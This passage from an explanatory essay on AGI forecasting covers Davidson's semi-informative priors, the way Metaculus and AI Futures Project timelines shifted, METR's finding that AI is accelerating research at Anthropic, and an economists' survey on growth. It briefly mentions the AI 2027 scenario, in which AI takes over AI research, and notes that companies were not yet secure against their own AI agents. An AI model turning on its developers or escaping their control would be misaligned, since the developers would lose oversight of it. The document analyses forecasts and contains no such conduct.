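- the definition of a trial.

After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(1/f + n/v). With one virtual success this becomes

1/(1/f + n),

and setting f to 1/2 gives back Laplace's rule. A smaller f has the same effect as a longer history of failure. Someone who starts at 1/300 is in the same position as a follower of Laplace who has already watched 298 trials fail.

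Davidson's central value for f, when a trial is a calendar year, is 1/300. After 64 years without AGI, the chance of it arriving in 2021 is 1/364, and the chance of it not arriving by the end of 2036 is 363/379. The probability of AGI by 2036 is therefore 16/379, or 4.2 percent, about a fifth of Laplace's figure. The date by which AGI is as likely as not moves from 2085 under Laplace's rule to 2383.

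The number of virtual successes matters less. Davidson chose it by asking how much failure should sensibly lower an estimate. Suppose someone starts at 1/100 and sees 50 failures, which she would expect about 60 percent of the time. With a tenth of a virtual success, her estimate would fall to 1/600, which he thinks is a wild overreaction. With ten virtual successes, it would hardly move, from 1/100 to 1/105. He prefers a value between a half and one, and with f at 1/300, varying it within that range only moves the figure for 2036 between 3.6 and 4.2 percent.

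Trial length also stops being a problem if the user picks f to match a belief about a longer period. Someone who thinks AGI had a 10 percent chance of arriving within the first 20 years would set f to 1/181 for yearly trials or 1/2161 for monthly trials. Both give a 6.2 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

The result depends mostly on f, as the probabilities below show. They all cover a 16-year period and assume yearly trials from 1957 and one virtual success.

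| First-trial probability | 1957–1972, before any failure | 2021–2036, after 64 failures | 2027–2042, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 19.8% | 18.4% |
| 1/100 | 13.9% | 8.9% | 8.6% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Someone who thought from the start that AGI was unlikely to come soon should change her forecast less after years without it. If she expected it to take a thousand years, the first sixty-four years without success are no surprise, though they should sharply lower the forecast of someone who thought AGI would be easy.

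### Choosing the first-trial probability

To choose f, Davidson uses four reference classes, which are groups of past events that resemble the attempt to build AGI. He asks how often the members of each group succeeded.

| Reference class | What it suggests for f | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a cautious view, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
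| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Other transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the class he trusts most, Davidson lists 11 achievements with a median completion time of 75 years. In 1930, for example, physicists had not yet discovered the strong nuclear force, but by 1945 there was an atomic bomb. Davidson allows for the fact that he picked these cases because they had succeeded. Taking the median at face value and setting f near 1/75 would put the probability of AGI by 2036 at about 10 percent. His cautious value of 1/300 gives the field a 25 percent chance of success in its first hundred years.

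The transformative technologies are supposed to keep f from being too high. Davidson counts two, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Two events in 10,000 years would suggest a yearly rate of 1/5000. But in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter account of the same work, he assumes that such an event is more likely in years when technology improves faster. Since technology now improves much faster than it did in ancient times, the estimate for 1957 rises to between 1/130 and 1/40. AGI is only one of the technologies that might transform society, so its own chance should be lower. The assumption about faster progress seems reasonable, but it raises the rate at least 38-fold, and two events are too few to test it.

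The class of technologies under development in 2020 is a check on the method. If AGI deserves a sizeable probability because scientists are working on it, then so do their other ambitious projects, and f must be low enough that the combined probabilities do not imply a transformative breakthrough every few years. The figure for mathematical conjectures comes from the research group AI Impacts, which found that an open conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being resolved in the next year. This class has the best data of the four, but it resembles AGI the least.

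Davidson settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 for the first-trial probability, without using a formula to combine the classes. He said he would pick around 1/300, perhaps higher, if he had to choose one number. He considers all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to the report, rightly treats the choice of classes as one of the report's most important parts, but it mistakenly gives 4 percent as Davidson's first-trial probability. That was his result for 2036, which he based on a first-trial probability of 1/300.

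### Researchers and computing power as trials

AI research involved a handful of people in 1960 and tens of thousands in 2020, so Davidson also tried two definitions of a trial other than the calendar year.

One of Davidson's definitions of a trial is based on the amount of research done. Each 1 percent increase in the total years people have spent on AI research is a trial, so a field that grows at a steady percentage rate gets the same number of trials every year. To set the probability of success per trial, he assumes that a field growing at the usual pace has the same chance of success each year as it does when trials are calendar years. He bases the usual pace on the American research workforce, which grew by 4.3 percent a year between 1930 and 2014. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11 percent a year, so AI research was completing roughly two and a half ordinary years'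 worth of trials in each calendar year. That gives 41 ordinary years' worth of trials between 2021 and 2036 instead of 16, but also 164 years' worth of failures before 2021 instead of 64. The resulting probability of AGI by 2036 is 41/504, or about 8 percent.

The other definition counts each 1 percent increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system so far as a trial. To decide how much computing power is equivalent to one more researcher, Davidson drew on an OpenAI study of image recognition. Over seven years, better algorithms had cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 44, or about five and a half doublings, while total research effort had doubled about once. So he treated a 1 percent increase in research as equal to about 5 percent more computing power. He also tried basing the estimate on biology, assuming a 50 percent chance of AGI by the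 time one system has used as much computation as a human brain does in its first 30 years (about 10^24 operations), or as much as the whole evolution of animal nervous systems (about 10^41). His central estimate with trials defined by computing power was 15 percent.

Of the biological versions, the evolutionary one assumes that AGI may need 10^17 times as much computation as the brain-lifetime one, yet it gives a higher probability for 2036, about 17 percent against 12. This is because Davidson starts the evolutionary count only when developers first use 10^21 operations, roughly what a brain performs in two weeks. Developers had passed that point only recently, so there were few failures to count. The brain-lifetime version gave even odds of AGI by about 2020, and the fact that AGI had not arrived lowered the later probabilities considerably. This framework gives the highest probabilities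 when the count starts late and the initial odds of success are high. The most extreme combination that Davidson reports reaches 28 percent.

To get a single estimate, he gave each of the three definitions an initial weight of 30 percent and left 10 percent for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then adjusted the weights by Bayes' rule, which reduced the weight on versions that had given AGI by 2020 a high probability. This adjustment can be large. If someone starts with equal weight on first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, the first has only 7 percent of the weight by 2020, and the adjustment lowers the probability of AGI by 2036 from 9.5 to 5.4 percent.

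Davidson's published central estimates were an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 (range 1 to 18 percent) and a 20 percent chance by 2100 (range 5 to 35 percent). He chose 2036 to allow comparison with Karnofsky, who had estimated at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by that year. Multiplying the 20 percent for this century by the midpoints of Nielsen's ranges for the two later steps gives a probability of 5.5 percent for the singularity.

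### When the event may never come

In all but one of these versions, each failure lowers the chance that the next trial succeeds. But people who have waited a long time for something often feel that it must be about to happen. The psychologists Ruma Falk, Abigail Lipson and Clifford Konold examined this in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function in a Fruitless Search* (1994), and losing hope and feeling that success is near can both be correct at once.

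One of their examples is a search for a letter that has an 80 percent chance of being in a desk with eight drawers. Each drawer is equally likely to hold it, so each starts with a 10 percent chance. Every empty drawer makes the letter less likely to be in the desk but more likely to be in the next drawer. After four empty drawers, the original probabilities that remain are 40 percent for the other four drawers combined and 20 percent for somewhere else. The probability that the letter is in the desk has fallen to 40/60, or 67 percent, and the probability that it is in the next drawer has risen to 10/60, or 17 percent. After seven empty drawers, both are 33 percent.

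The same thing can happen with AGI. Suppose someone gives 50 percent to "never" and spreads the other 50 percent evenly over the hundred years after 1956, so that each year starts with a 0.5 percent chance. If 70 years pass without AGI, the remaining 30 years hold 15 points of the original probability and "never" still holds 50. The chance of AGI ever arriving has then fallen from 50 percent to 15/65, or 23 percent, but the chance of it arriving in the next year has risen from 0.5 percent to 0.5/65, or 0.77 percent. The hazard rate would keep rising until the last of the hundred years, when it would reach almost 1 percent.

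How likely AGI still seems after decades without success depends heavily on the probability initially given to "never". If that were only 10 percent, the chance of AGI ever arriving would still be 73 percent after 70 years, and the chance of it arriving in the next year would have risen from 0.9 to 2.4 percent. Two people who start with different probabilities for "never" can therefore disagree about whether the same seven decades are discouraging.

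Under Davidson's rule, by contrast, the chance that AGI is possible and the chance that it arrives next year both decline slowly. He tested the rule with a 20 percent initial chance that AGI is impossible and f = 1/300 otherwise. After 64 failures, the chance that it is impossible rises only to 23 percent, because that many failures were likely even if AGI was possible. The chance of AGI next year falls from 0.27 to 0.21 percent. If he starts from f = 1/10 instead, the chance that AGI is impossible rises to 67 percent, which he considers implausible and counts as a reason to avoid such high values of f.

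The two patterns differ because a drawer search has a limited number of places to look, and each empty drawer uses one up. A year of AI research is like an empty drawer only if we have some idea of the maximum number of years the work could take. Davidson sets no such limit and treats each year as another draw with the same unknown odds, so failures suggest that the odds are poor. A deadline also has problems, since the person who spread her credence over a hundred years would have to conclude at the end of 2056 that AGI will never come. In practice, she would admit that the deadline had been wrong.

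Davidson accepts that his rule cannot represent a deadline, and for computing power he tried a model that has one. It spreads 80 percent of the probability evenly over the 20 powers of ten between 10^21 and 10^41 operations and leaves 20 percent for more than that. Each power of ten starts with a 4 percent chance. By 2020 developers had passed 2.7 of them without producing AGI, which raises the chance for each of the rest to about 4.5 percent, as in the desk example. This model gives a 15 percent chance of AGI by 2036 if spending on the largest system grows to $100 million, and 29 percent if it grows to $100 billion.

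### What counts as the first trial

It is hard to say what the first trial was. Researchers in 1957 wrote programs that played draughts and proved theorems, but none of these was an attempt at AGI with one chance in 300 of working. Later researchers built on what they learned. If AGI needs many discoveries in a certain order, the chance of achieving it was practically zero in the early years and has risen since, which contradicts the assumption that every trial has the same odds.

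The start date is also disputable. Davidson considers 1945, when the first digital computer appeared, about 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols, and even 5000 BC, since people have always tried to save themselves work. With f at 1/300, a start in 1650 lowers the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 to 2.3 percent, and a start in 5000 BC lowers it to 0.2 percent. But it would be absurd to give a Bronze Age year the same chance of producing AGI as 2020. When Davidson weights the years by population, economic growth or technical progress, all the time before 1956 counts as 139 to 220 modern years, and the probability stays near 3 percent.

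Davidson answers the objection about constant odds by saying that the trials are only a device for producing a probability distribution over the total effort that AGI will require. We can judge that distribution directly. With one virtual success, f = 1/300 means that in 1956 there were even odds of success within 299 years. We can understand and dispute that claim without picturing a first trial. It also shows how pessimistic his central value is compared with the median of 75 years for the achievements on his own list.

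He also built models in which AGI has several independent parts, each with its own series of trials. For a fair comparison, he kept the chance of success in the first hundred years at 25 percent. This makes success much less likely in the early years and more likely in the later ones. The probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2 percent to 5.4 percent with two parts and 6.9 percent with a hundred. In a version where the parts must be completed one after another, the yearly chance of success after about fifty years is within a factor of two of that in the original model.

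This defence works only as long as we claim not to know how many parts are missing. Suppose that three independent parts were unsolved at the end of 2020, after 64 years of failure on each. Under Laplace's generous rule, each has a 20 percent chance of being solved by 2036, and the chance of solving all three by then is less than 1 percent. But the chance of solving all three by 2120 is still 22 percent. These results also depend heavily on the assumption of independence. If researchers had already solved 997 out of 1,000 parts, those successes would not change the model's odds for the last three, and few people would reason that way.

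### Six more messages

A larger weakness is that the rule ignores what AI systems can do. If 2026 ends without AGI, the isolated person will have received six more messages since 2020, all negative. With f at 1/300, the chance of AGI in the following year will have fallen from 1/364 to 1/370, or from 0.275 to 0.270 percent. The rule would give the same figure whether AI had made no progress since 2020 or had learned to do half of all office work.

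Counting researchers or computing power instead of years helps less than one might expect. A boom in investment adds trials to the coming years, which raises the probability of AGI. But if those trials pass without AGI, they count as extra failures and lower the estimate for each later trial. Davidson notes that the rapid growth in the number of researchers is probably a sign that earlier work went well, but none of his models accounts for this.

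Forecasts for a fixed date fall as years pass without AGI, mainly because fewer years remain. In the yearly version, the probability of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2 percent at the end of 2020 to 2.6 percent at the end of 2026, when ten of the 16 years remain. Davidson calculated that his overall estimate of 8 percent would fall to 4.6 percent if there was no AGI by the end of 2025. Losing five of the 16 years would by itself lower it to about 5.5 percent. The rest of the drop is probably due to the failures, which lower the probability more in the versions that count several trials per year.

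In 2021 Davidson thought the missing evidence made his near-term figures too high. The systems of the time were plainly far from AGI, so AGI in 2022 would have surprised a person who could see them, but not the isolated person. As systems improve, the same omission can make the figures too low, because the isolated person never hears about the measured progress that leads forecasters who follow the field to revise their dates.

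The rule also has trouble telling goals apart, and barely distinguishes one from another. Someone who used it in 1956 to forecast a program that plays chess like a grandmaster might have chosen much the same reference classes as for AGI. Davidson admits that a small change in the definition would probably not affect his judgements. He does not think the rule would assign too high a probability to wild events such as discovering the philosopher's stone, because people have sought it for much longer, there is no serious scientific work on it now, and it may well be impossible. But the user makes all of those corrections by choosing the inputs, so someone who wanted a high probability for the philosopher's stone could get one.

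### What the prior is for

Davidson offers 8 percent as a starting point, not as his full opinion. He calls it "semi-informative" because it uses general knowledge about research projects but leaves out the state of AI, expert opinion and any estimate of how far there is to go. Someone who arrives at 5 percent this way can then consider whether everything else she knows should raise or lower it. Davidson also describes cases where the exercise is pointless, such as predicting when the next iPhone will come out after Apple has announced the date. Where progress towards a goal is steady and measurable, as it long was for the number of transistors on a chip, he says it is better to extend the trend.

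The prior is most useful against the argument that AGI must be far off because people have tried for so long without success. Davidson found that the failures alone cannot justify a probability much below 5 percent for AGI by 2036. Even someone who began with Laplace's 50 percent and counted failures back to 5000 BC, weighted for the slower pace of earlier times, would end up between 5 and 7 percent. Sceptics who say 1 percent must therefore be relying on something else, either an initial belief that AGI would take many centuries or evidence about today's systems, and they can fairly be asked to defend it. When counted from 1956, the failures also tend to keep the probability below 15 percent unless other evidence raises it.

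Such evidence could easily outweigh the prior. Starting from 8 percent, observations three times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't would raise the probability to 21 percent, and observations ten times as likely would raise it to 47 percent. Varying f across Davidson's range, from 1/1000 to 1/100, changes the yearly version's estimate by a factor of six. Counting the years without success doesn't help determine how hard AGI looked in 1956 or how much the systems built since then should change the estimate, so a reader who wants a probability for 2036 has to judge both.

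## When forecast dates move: Metaculus, expert panels and the AI Futures Project

Unlike the isolated person in Davidson's thought experiment, forecasters who follow the field learn what AI systems can do, and they change their dates. Between August 2025 and November 2026, several prominent forecasts moved by about a year or more, and some moved later and then earlier. A forecaster can postpone a date without having made any mistake.

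### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts into a single probability distribution. For its question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), a single system must be able to do four things. It must pass a Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest. It must score 90 percent on Winograd sentences, which require working out what a pronoun refers to. It must beat three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams. And it must learn to explore every room of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play.

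A second question, about the "first general AI system", has a harder test. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a betting market that copies the question, describes a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send the machine images and audio as they try to expose it. The system must also do well on broad tests of knowledge and programming and have general robotic skills. The blog Forecasting AI Futures cites the requirement to assemble a model Ferrari as an example of these skills.

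| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI, median | Time remaining | First general AI, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 20 months | – |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 months | June 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 25 months | October 2032 |
| About 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 10 months | 8 November 2030 |

The median Metaculus date for weakly general AI moved 16 months later in the first eleven months, even as AI systems improved a great deal. It then moved almost a year earlier in about three months. Metaculus users can list factors that might change the date, but these do little to explain the moves. In October 2025, the factor "AI become student of arts university in Vienna" had 22 votes on the question (Anthony, 2020), while power-grid delays and export controls on chips had none.

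### How fast a median should recede

Suppose the hazard rate for an event is 5 percent every year. The chance that it doesn't happen in the next t years is 0.95^t, which falls to one-half after ln 0.5 / ln 0.95, or 13.5 years. A forecaster at the start of 2027 would therefore give mid-2040 as the median date. If ten years then pass without the event, her median becomes mid-2050. Her date has moved one year later every year, even though she has learned nothing new about the hazard rate and has made no error. Over the same ten years, her probability that the event will happen by mid-2040 has fallen from 50 to 16 percent.

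How fast a forecaster's median date moves later depends on her assumptions. If she spreads her probability evenly over the next 20 years, the median moves six months later for each year that passes without the event. Under Davidson's rule with one virtual success, it moves two years later each year, so the rule that gives his central median of 2383 would have given 2255 in 1956.

The same reasoning explains most of what happened on Metaculus. In August 2025, users put a quarter of their probability before 9 January 2026 and another quarter after 5 June 2030. By late July 2026, roughly 36 percent of that probability was on dates that had passed. If we discard that part, rescale the rest and assume that probability was spread evenly between the quartiles, the new median is July 2029. That is probably somewhat too late, since the probability thins out towards later dates, but it is well after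 the actual median of August 2028. The passing of time is therefore enough to explain the whole delay, even if no users concluded that progress was slowing down.

Some users also fail to update old forecasts. The October 2026 Metaculus distribution put a quarter of the probability before 23 September 2026, a date that had apparently already passed. A few users may have thought that an existing system met the criteria and only needed to be tested, but many had probably just not returned to update their forecasts. Discarding that quarter would move the median from September 2027 to about October 2028, or a little earlier.

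The question's criteria are another reason to treat the date with caution. Companies have little to gain from keeping SAT exams out of their training data or teaching their best models a game from 1984. The question stays open until someone tests a system and announces the result, so the date partly reflects whether forecasters expect anyone to run the tests. This may be why a system could amaze its users without bringing the date any closer.

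The median date for general AI has moved more steadily in recent years. In 2020 it was about fifty years away. By December 2024 it was 2031, by October 2025 it had slipped to 2033, and within a year it fell to 2030. But this date does not fit well with users' other answers. They expect a superintelligent AI about 28 months after the first weakly general one, which would be January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Medians from different groups of users need not add up exactly, and superintelligence would not strictly require a robot that can build a model car. Still, no single forecaster holds all of these dates, which matters to anyone using them to plan.

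### Extrapolating from the length of tasks

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes its reasoning as well as its dates. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. The group considered 2027 the single most likely year, but its median dates were later, and many readers mistook 2027 for the date it expected. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing, and that changing the scenario to match would have been annoying.

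The most likely year can be far from the median. With a constant hazard rate of 5 percent a year, the next year is always the most likely, but the median is more than 13 years away. When news articles in January 2026 discussed the group's newer, later dates, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that their views had shifted gradually.

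Their main method at the time relied on a measurement by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR times how long skilled people need for various programming tasks, and then finds the length of task that a model completes 50 or 80 percent of the time. This length, the model's time horizon, has grown roughly exponentially. To get a date, the forecaster decides what horizon would be enough for an "automated coder", which the project defines as AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using it for programming. If the present horizon is h, the required one is H, and the horizon doubles every T months, the wait is

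T × log₂(H/h).

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed two of these inputs. New models had kept to the fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon, at 80 percent reliability, from three years of work to one, because Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 had impressed him. For example, if the present horizon is two hours and a working year is 2,000 hours, the old inputs give a wait of 64 months and Kokotajlo's new ones give 40. About three-quarters of the difference comes from the shorter doubling time, which can at least be checked against METR's data. The rest comes from the lower required horizon, which is a matter of judgement.

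Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They also gave some weight to the revenue of Anthropic's coding tool, which had passed $2.5 billion a year within nine months of its release, and a little to the views of researchers at AI companies who stuck to even earlier dates.

By August they were less happy with the method. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project acknowledges that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree about whether the doublings will speed up. In the example above, if each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, ten doublings take 26 months instead of 40, and the horizon becomes infinite at 40 months.

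So the group added two other methods. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, and the other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift is currently 2, that uplift minus one doubles every 5 months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

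This makes the forecast depend on an uncertain starting point instead of an uncertain endpoint. A METR study had found uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought that programmers who valued AI highly had been less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff had found an average of 4. The same calculation gives 33 months if uplift starts at 1.2 and 13 months if it starts at 4.

Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because all three methods gave him nearly the same date. That seems a weak reason, since he chose the inputs for all three. The group says it tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but concedes that it may have unconsciously favoured its existing views. It also says its dates are conditional on development going as fast as the technology allows. An unconditional forecast would have to account for wars, laws and deliberate pauses, and would be later.

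### Grading a scenario against events

Forecasters can also compare the early chapters of a detailed scenario with events and adjust the later ones. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated how fast each measure had moved relative to the scenario. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5 percent, less than a fifth of the expected gain.

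They put the overall pace at about 65 percent of the scenario's. The scenario, published in April 2025, has its takeoff starting 21 months later, in January 2027. At 65 percent of that pace, this would take 32 months, so the takeoff would begin in late 2027 and, by the same arithmetic, end in mid-2029. They moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff.

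Lifland and Kokotajlo got 65 percent by averaging over categories of prediction, but the mean over individual predictions was 75 percent. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that most of the 65 percent came from benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while the speed-up of AI research, on which the whole scenario depends, was only 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted. This objection is serious, even though part of the shortfall arose because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers when the scenario began, since that revision means the scenario started from a mistaken estimate.

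More data raised the grade to about 75 percent in July 2026 and to a range of 70 to 90 percent in August. At 75 percent, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The group marked itself down on other points because China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, which the scenario predicted would have happened by then, and because Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against their own AI agents.

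### The revision of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that scores on a capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. On that estimate, AI alone would have made the scores grow about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

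Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Project's model, the most aggressive one, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that milestone, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of reaching it before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

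| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the trend in AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up gained per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

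These estimates agree to within about a year and a half, but they rest largely on evidence about one company, Anthropic, and several use its staff's estimates of their own productivity. Users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Outsiders cannot check much of the other evidence. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

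Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds, though she called this extrapolation naive. The writer Ramez Naam disputes the trend itself. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares the extrapolations with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Real research is messier than a benchmark with a right answer, and the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations imply. His objection is strongest against forecasts built on time horizons. It is weaker against METR's new result because he had little data from Anthropic, although the capability index behind that result is also built from benchmarks.

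### An expert panel with later dates

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, gets much later dates from its panel of AI experts. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey in April and May, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median year for that agreement was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047.

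The panel's date of 2050 is a conditional forecast, so it is easy to misread. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would give AGI by 2050 a probability of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent, and her unconditional median would be later than 2050. The panel's definition is also strict. AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and a majority of experts must accept that it does. This explains some of the twenty-year gap between the panel and Metaculus, but probably not all of it, because the Metaculus question also has a strict condition, the robot.

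The panel's short-range forecasts of benchmark scores have already proved too low. The institute itself concluded that recent results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compared a wider set of forecasts with 18 months of events and found the same pattern. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Anyone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have forecast well. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow.

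Forecasters who underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks could still be right about 2050. A person can misjudge how soon AI will pass exams and be right about how long it will take to replace every kind of lawyer and manager, much the same distinction that Naam draws. But most forecasters base their long-range dates partly on short-range expectations. If AI does in one year what an expert expected to take three, she should move her long-range dates earlier too, unless she can explain why the two are unconnected.

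### Revisions that one can see coming

Bayes' rule does limit how a forecast may move. For any claim H and possible evidence E,

P(H) = P(E) · P(H | E) + P(not E) · P(H | not E).

Under conservation of expected evidence, a person's credence today should equal the average of the credences she might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If she expects her credence to be higher next year on average, she should raise it now.

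The rule applies to the probability of a fixed claim, such as AGI by 2030, but not to a median date, which can move later in a predictable way, as it does under a constant hazard rate. The rule also doesn't require upward and downward moves to be equally common. Suppose a person gives AGI by 2030 a 40 percent chance, and thinks there is one chance in ten that a dramatic acceleration in the coming year will raise this to 80 percent. If there is no acceleration, her probability must fall to about 36 percent. She can be 90 percent sure that she will revise downwards and still obey the rule, because the upward move would be nine times as large as the downward one.

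The 10 percent chance of a rise of 40 percentage points cancels out the 90 percent chance of a fall of about 4.4 points.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, moved his AGI dates later in 2025. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) explains that he had thought unusually fast progress that year quite plausible, and it did not come. The same news could rightly have moved another forecaster's dates earlier if she had expected less progress than there was.

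The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the rule to AI in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. Some people give disaster a low probability today but expect to be far more worried once they see very capable systems. Carlsmith argues that if they can already foresee those systems, they should be more worried now. He suspects that people break the rule because an abstract argument moves them less than a machine they can see. Under the rule, someone whose credence is 10 percent can give herself at most a 20 percent chance of ever reaching 50 percent, since otherwise the average of her future credences would exceed 10 percent.

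The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about the reaction to METR's findings. He argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds its own successors) that anyone who revised their forecast heavily had made a mistake beforehand. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the safety document for its model Opus 5.5, and people at the AI companies had been warning of short timelines for months. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and worried that some people were now overreacting.

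A large revision does not by itself show that the earlier forecast broke the rule. If Kokotajlo really gave a speed-up of 1.7 less than a 4 percent chance, he was right to revise his forecast sharply when METR reported one. A better criticism is that 4 percent was already too low in November, given what Anthropic had published in September. He has at least moved his dates in both directions, to later years in 2025 and to earlier ones in 2026, as one would hope from an unbiased forecaster. The expert panel's benchmark forecasts have mostly been too low. If its members expect the next results to be higher than they forecast too, they have a reason to raise their forecasts now.

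The AI Futures Project says that uncertainty about when the automated coder will arrive should, on average, shrink over a year, but could easily grow. If progress looks fast, the range of plausible dates narrows to a few years, but if it looks slow, the range spreads over decades and a forecaster may be less certain of the date than before.

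## Asking economists about growth: the survey of 2025 and 2026

A forecaster who has settled on a date for AGI still has to estimate its effect on the economy. When an earlier poll asked leading economists whether AI would raise growth substantially, most agreed that it would raise growth but were unsure by how much. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected numerical forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public.

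The experts earned $100 an hour, and the survey took eight hours on average. Only about 3 percent of the 4,866 invited experts finished it. The economists who did were younger, more often European and less often cited than the whole group invited, and only two came from a list of Nobel laureates and other well-known names. Karger and colleagues therefore gave extra weight to experienced and North American economists, but left the other groups of respondents unadjusted.

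### Three scenarios for 2030

Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student | Runs laboratories that quickly improve solar cells | Does years of research in months or days |
| Freelance programming | About half of one-day jobs | Almost all jobs of up to five days | Better than any human |
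| Novels | Need heavy rewriting | Publishable after ordinary editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | Do so in any American home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world, faster than most people, and fix the plumbing |

An ability counted only if a machine had it about as reliably as a human professional and at no greater cost. The descriptions covered what AI could do, and respondents had to judge how much laws, habits or slow companies would delay its use. For each description, they gave the probability that a panel of experts, asked at the end of 2030, would choose it most often.

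They then forecast US growth, measured as the average annual rise in real GDP over 2025–2029 and over 2045–2049, and US labour force participation, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. For both, each person gave a median for every scenario and an unconditional median. They also gave 10th and 90th percentiles for the unconditional and rapid forecasts.

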